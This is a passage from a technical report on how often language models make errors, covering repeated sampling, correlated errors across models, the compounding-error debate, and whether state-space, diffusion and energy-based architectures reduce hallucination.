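| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
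| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Synthesis statements are the conclusions other researchers are most likely to build on. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score of these statements to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and the evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong. A reference checker would not catch such errors, because every paper cited for an overstated conclusion may be real.

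The figures are rough. The synthesis score is based on only 19 statements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%. That interval assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because the statements come from only three reports. Nearly half of the study's authors work for Edison Scientific, which develops Kosmos. When an expert was unsure about a statement because it was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be with the reports' original wording.

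Each Kosmos report contains three or four accounts of a discovery, each with about 25 claims. If errors were independent and occurred at the overall rate, only about three accounts in 1,000 would be error-free. The real share could be much higher if errors cluster, but three reports are too few to tell.

### Asking the same question many times

Asking a model the same question many times separates its consistent errors from its random ones. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. The first always gives the same answer to a given question, so it is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. The second gives the right answer to any question 70% of the time and each of the three wrong answers 10% of the time. Taking the most common answer from many attempts leaves the first model at 70% but brings the second close to 100%.

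Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference with a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

One version of the bias-variance decomposition represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct answer. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and the model's average. Both models in the example have an error of 0.6. For the consistent model, all of it is bias², while for the variable model, bias² is 0.12 and variance is 0.48. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the consistent model and 80% for the variable one.

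In one study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models answered each question at least 30 times. The tests included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were less consistent than shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

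Random errors are easier to reduce. When the team averaged the probabilities from E attempts by o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. A scientist who gets the same answer from ten runs of a system has therefore ruled out much of the variance but still does not know whether the answer is biased.

Majority voting does not always help when a model's answers vary between samples. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that repeated sampling corrects slips in reasoning but not gaps in knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact fails the same way each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which contradicts their explanation but supports their conclusion that sampling doesn't fill gaps in knowledge. For a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates, bias² and variance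 are equal. The variation shows that the model is guessing, and semantic entropy uses such variation to filter outputs, but adding more votes won't help find the right date.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Asking several models the same question would be a good check if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, since accurate models naturally agree on right answers.

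On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against 13% by chance. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

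On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer increased agreement by about seven percentage points, as did sharing a base architecture. But models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the team accounted for developer and architecture. This suggests that choosing models with different designs gives only limited protection against shared errors, possibly because the models learn from much of the same text.

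When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

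Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another, because the judge marks any mistake it shares as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, since most of the official answers were right on the 160 questions that all 37 models failed.

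### Whether errors must compound as text gets longer

Some critics hold that the way language models generate text makes errors inevitable. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token after another are "doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

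P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability halves after about 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%. LeCun was still making the same claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

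The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it relies on three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the text never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

A more general formula does not require the first two assumptions. Let e_t be the probability that token t makes a correct answer impossible, given that no earlier token has. Then P(correct) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), even if the errors at different tokens are dependent. This probability falls exponentially with length if every e_t is the same, but not if e_t shrinks quickly enough. If e_t is 1/(t + 1)², for example, the model has a 25% chance of going wrong on the first token and 11% on the second, but the probability that the whole text is correct stays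 above one half at any length.

Error rates also differ between texts, as in the reports with clustered errors. Their average error rate is 2%, from which LeCun's formula predicts that 13% of the reports are clean, but the true figure is 90%. Variation between texts can only make the formula underestimate the share of clean texts.

Arbuzov and colleagues focus on variation within a text. They cite research suggesting that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and propose that errors at these k "key" tokens determine whether the text is correct:

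P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the chance that the whole text is correct is 0.004%. If 90 key tokens have that rate and the others are always correct, the chance rises to 40%, but only because there are fewer errors in total. If the average over all 1,000 tokens stays at 1%, the key tokens must have an 11% error rate, and the chance is again close to zero. The proposal therefore depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this but acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates of key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

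The remaining assumption concerns whether a text can recover from an error. Miranda suggests a model in which a text can leave the right track and return. If it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step and, once off, a 9% chance per step of returning, it will be on track 90% of the time in the long run. Miranda proposes an experiment to test whether systems with a proof checker behave this way, but reports no results. Recovery helps most when only the final answer matters, as in a calculation where the model can detect and fix a slip. It helps less in a report of 100 claims, where a false claim stays on the page unless someone removes it.

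Experiments on long, simple tasks show that LeCun's formula is inaccurate and that models sometimes do worse than it predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

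The team then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on later steps, even though the grading did not count earlier mistakes against them. Errors were therefore not independent, and they made the decline faster than it would be at a constant error rate. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

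Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, compared formulas directly, using about 200,000 prompts for eight tasks such as addition and reversing a list. They found that (1 − r)^length did not fit the results well. They assume instead that small errors in attention add up over the length c of the task, and that the model fails when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly err. With two directions it reduces to:

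accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 20, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A formula like LeCun's, set to agree at length 100, would give 91% at length 20 and 40% at length 200. The measured pattern is a long stretch of near-perfect performance followed by a steep drop. The formula with r fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well on most tasks, but the results deviated systematically from it in some cases, and it failed completely in one.

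None of these tasks requires recalling a fact, so they provide little evidence about invented references. A model that has not learned a person's birthday is likely to get it wrong whether its output is a ten-word sentence or a book. Abandoning left-to-right generation might reduce errors that accumulate over long calculations, but not factual errors like this one, because Kalai and colleagues' bound does not depend on next-word prediction.

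### Wrong answers and refusals

*KGHaluBench* (2026) counts wrong answers and refusals separately. It asks models to describe subjects from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and classifies each response as matching the subject, hallucinated or abstaining. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same share of matching responses but very different hallucination rates:

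| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempts | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of responses that did not match | 49.0% | 95.9% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first three, and they show how much a "hallucination rate" depends on its denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions from several industries and academic fields, uses a rate like the one in the last row: the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. By this measure, Gemma almost always gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, even though its error rate per attempt is less than 1.5 times Llama's. The benchmark's main index also penalises wrong answers more than abstentions.

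Commercial models in KGHaluBench abstained more, with GPT-5-Mini declining 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declining 49.4%. This limits their hallucination rate to about half of all responses but makes them much less useful. The benchmark dates from February 2026, and neither was a frontier model by that autumn. *Beyond Questions*, from May 2026, suggests that newer models still make many errors when they write freely, since between 31% and 38% of GPT-5.4's statements were incorrect. That test measures how many known facts a model leaves out, not how often it declines to answer, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from KGHaluBench.

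### New topics and claims that nobody can grade

Measured error rates apply only to claims like those in the test. Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of claims about common subjects and 20% of claims about rare ones. Its error rate is 3.8% on a test where 90% of claims concern common subjects, and 18.2% in a laboratory where 90% concern rare ones. Anyone who knows both rates can correct for a different mix, but not for a topic that the test did not include. Trends from another model may not help estimate the missing rate either, since popularity had opposite effects on the precision of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

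Calibration can fail in the same way. A system that is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence about approved drugs may not be as reliable about compounds that chemists made last month. Checking this would require a new test, and by the time enough answers are known to run one, researchers may have moved on to other compounds.

All these measures also need someone to decide whether each claim is true. Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only for tasks with a known right answer. For open-ended questions, they could measure how much the answers varied, but not how wrong the answers were. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim by Kosmos is accurate, novel and significant, so experts must spend considerable time checking each report. An expert can look up a reference in a minute, but testing a proposed cause of a disease may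 take years of experiments. Published error rates therefore come mostly from claims that are easy to check, and a system's new hypotheses could be wrong much more often.

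## State-space, diffusion and energy-based models of text

State-space models replace attention with a running summary of everything read so far. Diffusion models gradually fill in a whole draft instead of writing from left to right, and energy-based models search for the answer with the best score. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors applies to any of these models if it is trained to match a distribution of text. A different network or writing order might still reduce errors that the bound does not cover, such as repeating a false sentence from a document or building on an early mistake.

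### Reading text into a fixed-size state

A state-space model reads one token at a time and keeps a state h, a list of numbers whose length never changes. When token t arrives, each layer does two calculations:

h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

Here x_t is the vector for the new token. The matrix A determines how much of the old state is kept, B determines how the new token changes the state, and C turns the state into an output, y_t, which goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes probabilities for the next token and samples one, as a transformer does.

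Suppose every quantity is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1. A token that adds 1 to the state contributes 0.9 one step later, 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. With a fixed A, a token giving the dose in a drug trial fades from the state as quickly as the word "the". Mamba avoids this by making B, C and the rate of decay depend on the current token. Training can then produce a network that changes its state very little at a filler word and a lot at a number.

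A state-space model does the same amount of work per token however long the text is, whereas attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. But the model's fixed-size state limits how much text it can copy exactly. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so such a state cannot store every possible passage of more than about 1,025 tokens. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, but gene sequences, DOIs and catalogue numbers are close to random. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Arora et al. (2024) and Jelassi et al. (2024) found that state-space models are worse than transformers at copying and recalling details from their input.

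### Mamba and attention models with the same training text

Most comparisons between architectures also involve different training data. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) avoided this by pairing Mamba models with Pythia models, a family of transformers. Both families were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and tokenized it in the same way. The study used five pairs of base models, ranging from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and always selected the most probable next token.

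The team first asked the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without any supporting text. Each model answered three correctly, and on 182 questions both gave a wrong answer. Removing attention had no visible effect on the models' ability to recall facts, though with scores this low the test could not have detected a small effect.

A second test covered 111 better-known facts, such as national capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of famous books. The team placed a false version of each fact among unrelated true statements, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and then asked about it. The false line came first, in the middle or last, in texts of 9 or 31 lines, which made 666 items per model. Every attention model above the smallest size repeated nearly all the planted falsehoods, while the Mamba models repeated fewer:

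| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, of 666 | Mamba, of 666 | Pythia, known facts | Mamba, known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 of 87 | 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 of 78 | 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 of 243 | 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 of 279 | 210 of 279 |

The last two columns cover 31-line texts about facts that both models in the pair had answered correctly without any text, so having learned more of the facts cannot be the only reason Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods. Three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2, all attention models from other families, repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in the longer texts.

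Mamba might also have repeated fewer falsehoods because it failed to pick up the planted line. To test this, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that a model had got wrong without any text, so that only the text could supply the answer. In 31-line texts, Mamba-790M answered all 14 such questions correctly and Mamba-2.8B answered seven of eight. The models in the smallest pair usually failed this check, so the team did not interpret their results. The check is weak for Mamba-1.4B, which repeated falsehoods least often, because only six facts were available and it got four right.

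Mamba may be able to find a line in the text but do so less reliably when its training favours a different answer, and the team could not rule this out. Some results suggest that Mamba's memory of the text fades. Mamba-2.8B repeated 93.7% of the falsehoods in 9-line texts and 76.3% in 31-line texts, and within the longer texts it repeated the fewest (63.1%) when the false line was in the middle. Pythia-2.8B's rate hardly changed with length or position. Across the four larger pairs, Mamba models repeated 67% of the false capitals but only 35% of the false book authors, perhaps because a famous title and its author nearly always occur together in training text.

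The study has other limits. Mamba and Pythia differ in more than attention, the texts were artificial, and a program scored the answers by matching strings. No model had more than 3 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Mamba's rate also varied irregularly with size (64%, 81%, 28% and 85% of the 666 items), which suggests that the details of each training run matter as well as the architecture.

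Repeating the planted line was not exactly a mistake, because the prompt included two worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. A scientist who gives a model a new paper correcting an old result usually wants it to follow the paper. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency that protects Mamba from false documents would also make it miss correct ones.

### Whether an early mistake causes later ones

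A left-to-right model cannot change a word it has already written. If its first claim is wrong, it may add others that fit the mistake. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues took from three chat models 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

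Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked as well as replacing it with the correct one. After the different wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations had no errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference well within chance. The result with the correct fact is therefore not strong evidence that early mistakes kept the models from producing correct answers later. When the team asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 answers. They had not learned these facts, so an early mistake could not have suppressed the correct answer.

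SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which makes this result likely. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on facts they could state correctly, and found that the models defended an early wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked separately. The ability to revise a draft could help with such errors.

### Filling in a masked draft

A diffusion language model learns by restoring damaged text. During training, a program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token in a document with that probability. The network then predicts the missing tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to the original tokens.

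To write an answer, the system works through the same task from the beginning:

1. It places a fixed number of masks after the prompt.

2. The network computes a probability distribution for every masked position at once.

3. The program fills in the positions where the network is most confident and leaves the rest masked.

4. The network reads the partly filled draft, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

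If x_k is the draft at step k, the network's prediction for the complete text x_0 is:

p(x_0 | x_k) = Π p(x_0^i | x_k), over all masked positions i

When a masked diffusion model fills several positions in one step, it draws each token independently. If a draft reads "The salt was [mask] [mask]" and the prompt makes "sodium chloride" and "potassium iodide" equally likely, drawing both words at once will produce "sodium iodide" or "potassium chloride" half the time. Both are real salts, but neither fits the prompt. Filling one position per step avoids this problem because the second prediction can depend on the first word, but it loses most of diffusion's speed advantage.

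Most diffusion language models still use a transformer. LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has a network similar to Meta's LLaMA-3, but its attention covers the text on both sides of each position. Diffusion models also differ from standard language models in their training task and the order in which they generate words. Many cannot revise a word after filling it in, although newer ones, such as LLaDA2.1, allow some editing.

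### Diffusion and left-to-right models compared

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models. It paired LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, which is similar in size and network design. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are a closer match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights. The comparison used base models and three tasks from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark: short factual questions, long answers, and questions about things that don't exist.

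| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: hallucination rate | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Short answers: correct | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Long answers: precision | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Non-existent subjects treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion model did worse in both pairs on all four measures. The gap was much smaller between Dream and Qwen, which began with the same knowledge, so part of LLaDA's disadvantage probably comes from its training rather than from diffusion. The Dream comparison is still imperfect, because converting Qwen into a diffusion model required further training, which may have changed what it could recall. All four models did too badly to be useful as sources of facts.

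Guo and Tan blame the gap partly on the fact that the models cannot change a word once they have filled it in, so an early mistake stays in the draft, as it does in left-to-right writing. To test whether more steps would help, they varied the number from 128 to 1,024 on the long answers. LLaDA's score hardly changed, and it filled in its drafts mostly from left to right anyway. Dream, which used a less sequential order, improved with every increase.

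The errors often looked different from those of left-to-right models. The researchers examined 200 faulty outputs by hand and counted three patterns, some of which occurred together:

- In incomplete denoising, the output contained fragments or empty symbols that imitated the form of a sentence. It affected 60% of LLaDA's faulty outputs and 44% of Dream's.
- In context intrusion, the text switched abruptly to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial, after the model placed a common word from that subject later in the draft. This affected 38% and 58%.
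- In premature termination, the answer stopped suddenly or broke apart where separately written pieces failed to join (18% and 13%).

A reader would notice most of these failures at once. They make a system less useful but are less dangerous in a scientific report than a fluent sentence with an invented result. They may also be less common than the test suggests, since the models had to fill in blocks of up to 1,024 tokens, longer than they were trained for. Guo and Tan did not test the newer models that can edit their drafts.

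### Descriptions of images

Images provide a clearer test of whether a claim is supported, because a grader can check whether an object is in the picture. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compares six diffusion models that answer questions about images with seven left-to-right models. The diffusion models were competitive with most of the left-to-right models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, but InternVL2.5, a left-to-right model, was the most accurate.

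They then asked the models to describe 500 photographs and counted the objects mentioned that were not there. Dream-VL, a diffusion model, did best, with 11.7% of the objects it mentioned missing from the picture. InternVL2.5 came next with 12.6%, but Dream-VL's captions were about eight words shorter on average. The other five diffusion models ranged from 15.1% to 19.8%.

Dimple, which uses diffusion, and LLaVA-Next, which generates text from left to right, were trained on the same data. Of the objects mentioned in Dimple's captions, 19.6% were not in the picture, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA-Next. At least one such object appeared in 34.5% of Dimple's captions and 30.1% of LLaVA-Next's. Both models were 88.0% accurate on the easiest yes-or-no questions. Their results match on all five measures reported for those questions, which would be an unusual coincidence and may be a copying error.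 On the two harder sets of questions, Dimple was two percentage points less accurate.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that diffusion training adds to hallucination, but their evidence is modest. The difference between captions is 4.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about six points if we treat the captions as independent. They also acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of other differences between models, such as the part of the network that processes images.

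A further experiment changed only the writing order, making Dimple fill in its captions from left to right, one token at a time, with the same weights. Language errors such as repetition and unnatural phrasing fell from 13.8% of captions to 2.0%. The share of objects that were not in the picture fell from 19.6% to 16.2%. The paper calls this a modest improvement and argues that the remaining errors come from how well the model connects words to images, but the improvement closes about two-thirds of the gap with LLaVA-Next. Another model, LaViDa-LLaDA, improved by less than one point, so writing order seems to matter more for some models than for others.

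Extra steps also did little to make these models check their first guesses. On 1,000 difficult questions about bird species, LaViDa-LLaDA tended to choose the longest option. When the correct option was the short one, its accuracy was 6.4%, and in at least 909 cases its prediction was wrong at the first step and never changed, although the program allowed changes until the last step.

The order in which the models fill in words is a possible warning sign of errors. In captions that two of the models generated over 128 steps, words for objects not in the picture appeared 22 to 26 steps later than words for real ones. A randomly chosen false object appeared later than a randomly chosen real one about 70% of the time for one model and 67% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is too weak to decide which words to delete, but left-to-right models have no equivalent.

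### Searching for the answer with the lowest energy

An energy-based model doesn't have to produce an answer directly. Given a question x and a candidate answer y, it computes a single number, the energy E(x, y), which should be low when the two fit together. A search then looks for the answer with the lowest energy. If the answer is a list of numbers, the search can use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the answer in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

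y ← y − α·∇_y E(x, y)

The step size α controls how far the answer moves at each step. Suppose the answer is a single number y and the energy is (y − 3)². Starting from 0 with α = 0.25, the search moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and keeps approaching 3. If training had wrongly placed the minimum at 5, the search would approach 5 in the same way. Whether the search leads to a true answer therefore depends on how the model learned to assign energies.

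Text is made of separate words, so the method needs adjustment. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), describes a version that starts with a random probability distribution over the next token. A transformer assigns that distribution an energy based on the text so far. The program computes how changing each probability would alter the energy, adjusts the distribution, and repeats until the energy settles. It can take more steps for difficult tokens. This version scores one next token at a time rather than a complete answer, and it still relies on attention.

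Gladstone and colleagues report that their energy-based transformer improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer as they increased resources such as data and model size. Extra computation when answering also improved its language modelling by 29% more than it improved the standard transformer's. These results measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it makes fewer false claims.

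One argument for energy-based models is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, seeing whether a path through a maze crosses a wall is easier than finding a path. The maze contains everything needed for that check, but checking whether a cited paper exists requires a catalogue, which a network trained only on text cannot access unless somebody connects it.

### When low energy means "true"

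Gladstone and colleagues define energy as an unnormalised probability, so that the probability of y given x is proportional to e^(−E(x, y)). Lowering an answer's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. If training matches these probabilities to ordinary text, low-energy answers are typical of that text. In the example of a trial that enrolled 30 patients, the network gave "100" a probability of 0.12 and "30" a probability of 0.05. Their energies are 2.12 and 3.00, so a search that always found the lowest energy would choose the wrong number, 100.

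Puzzles are different because training can use answers that are known to be right. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, built a small model that solves puzzles by lowering an energy. It does not adjust the answer itself but a hidden state z, from which another part of the network reads off the answer:

z_{t+1} = z_t − α·∇_z E(z_t; x)

In practice, the program also adds a little random noise and keeps z within a fixed range. It stops when the slope of the energy is close to zero. If it searches from several starting points, it keeps the answer whose state has the lowest energy.

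With 1.8 million parameters, the model solved 99.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a test of 422,786 difficult sudokus, on its first attempt. Choosing the lowest-energy result of five attempts raised this to 99.9%. On a set of mazes, it found the required path 87.4% of the time with one attempt and 88.3% with five. It also solved nearly all the problems in two tasks with many valid solutions, placing queens on a chessboard and colouring graphs. Replacing the descent on the energy with a directly learned update, while keeping the rest of the training setup, lowered first-attempt accuracy on Sudoku from 99.0% to 60.1%.

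Chen and colleagues point out that the search can settle on a wrong answer. They therefore trained the model to settle when its answer matched the known solution and to keep moving otherwise. Without that part of the training, accuracy dropped to 45.3%. The link between low energy and truth therefore came from training on many correct answers. The study covers only structured puzzles, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for language.

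Sudoku may also be too easy to be an informative test. Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, used a learned version of an energy function that Hopfield and Tank devised in the 1980s. The model solved 99.996% of Sudoku-Extreme after 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor. Whittington sees this as evidence for energy-based methods, but also warns against judging whether a technique will work on larger problems by testing it on puzzles that a simple method can solve.

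In another experiment, energy was almost unrelated to correctness. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) trained an energy model to assign lower energy to some sequences of hidden states than to others, and a separate decoder to turn hidden states into answers. On arithmetic, the final energy correlated at only 0.073 with the size of the error, so it accounted for about half a percent of the variation. The system could hardly do arithmetic, and its energy was almost the same everywhere, so this result reflects a failed training run more than a general limit.

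The logic task is more informative because the system started out with good answers. Decoding the first hidden state directly scored about 95%, but decoding after the search had lowered the energy scored about 56%. Johansson found that the search moved the hidden state into regions the decoder had never seen in training, and that the energy had learned the shape of a sequence instead of the correctness of an answer. On shortest-path problems, the energy fell steadily in every example shown, but accuracy was between 0% and 3%. The paper proposes two remedies but does not report full results for them, and its experiments are small. The paper does show that falling energy is evidence of a better answer only if training has tied the two together.

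Researchers could try training an energy function for factual claims on statements that experts have marked true or false. Such a model would be the kind of judge that Kalai and colleagues describe, and it would have the same difficulty with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A learned energy function has more information to use when claims follow from visible rules, as in Sudoku, or from measurements given in the question.

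### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun argues against left-to-right generation because errors compound: if each token has probability e of being wrong, the chance that an output of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. He also proposes building world models that learn from video, sensors and other records of the physical world. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but argues that they imitate language without knowing facts and will not lead to human-level intelligence.

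His design, which he introduced in 2022, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network turns an observation x into a representation s_x, a list of numbers that describes it. Another turns a later observation y into s_y. A predictor then estimates the later representation from the earlier one and an action a, and the energy is the squared distance between prediction and result:

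E(x, a, y) = ‖Pred(s_x, a) − s_y‖²

A model that predicts the next frame of a video has to account for every pixel. In a video of a culture dish, most of those pixels are noise, and a biologist may care only about how far a colony has spread. A JEPA can leave the noise out of its representations and predict the rest. However, training must prevent the networks from giving every observation the same representation, because the distance between the predicted and actual representations would then always be zero even though the model had learned nothing.

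A system with such a model would act by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal. VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun's argument that such systems are controllable because "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This guarantee applies only to the predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that a drug will shrink a tumour, the predicted result can meet the goal while the treatment fails.

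Kalai and colleagues' bound does not cover a JEPA, which, like AlphaFold 2, does not model a distribution of text. But a JEPA would help little with many of the facts that language models invent, such as a date of birth or the page number of an article. Other observations do not determine these details, so a JEPA may leave them out, and a system that needed them would have to look them up. A scientist who wants a written conclusion would also need a way to turn representations into words, and that step could introduce mistakes, as Johansson's decoder did.

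### What AMI Labs and Logical Intelligence have shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, according to the Financial Express article *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product within months. AMI Labs has partnered with Nabla, a digital health company, and LeCun has mentioned manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics as possible uses, but he gave no date for a first model.

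*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still describing language models as a dead end at the RAISE conference in July 2026. The same month, Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, an article on AMI's head of research and innovation, Pascale Fung, presented the design argument that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate images. By September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, the secrecy of AMI and similar companies was making it hard for outsiders to assess their progress. AMI does not appear to have published any test of how its models affect factual errors.

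Logical Intelligence, an American company that named LeCun as founding chair of its research board in January 2026, makes stronger claims. Its founder, Eve Bodnia, said its energy-based model, Kona 1.0, showed "the first credible signs of AGI". In the same announcement, the company offered a public demonstration of Kona competing with language models at Sudoku, and said pilot projects in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors would start within the quarter. Whittington's result makes the demonstration less impressive, because Sudoku suits energy functions so well that even a very simple one can learn it almost instantly.

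Logical Intelligence told Business Today that Kona is a layer that decides which actions other software may take, and "not a chatbot, assistant or generator" (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*). Such a layer could be valuable where engineers can write down what is allowed, such as the safe pressure in a pipe, but very few scientific claims come with rules that complete.

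In September 2026, the company's Patrick Hillmann was promoting Kona for its deterministic results, according to TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. A language model that always picks the most probable token is also deterministic.

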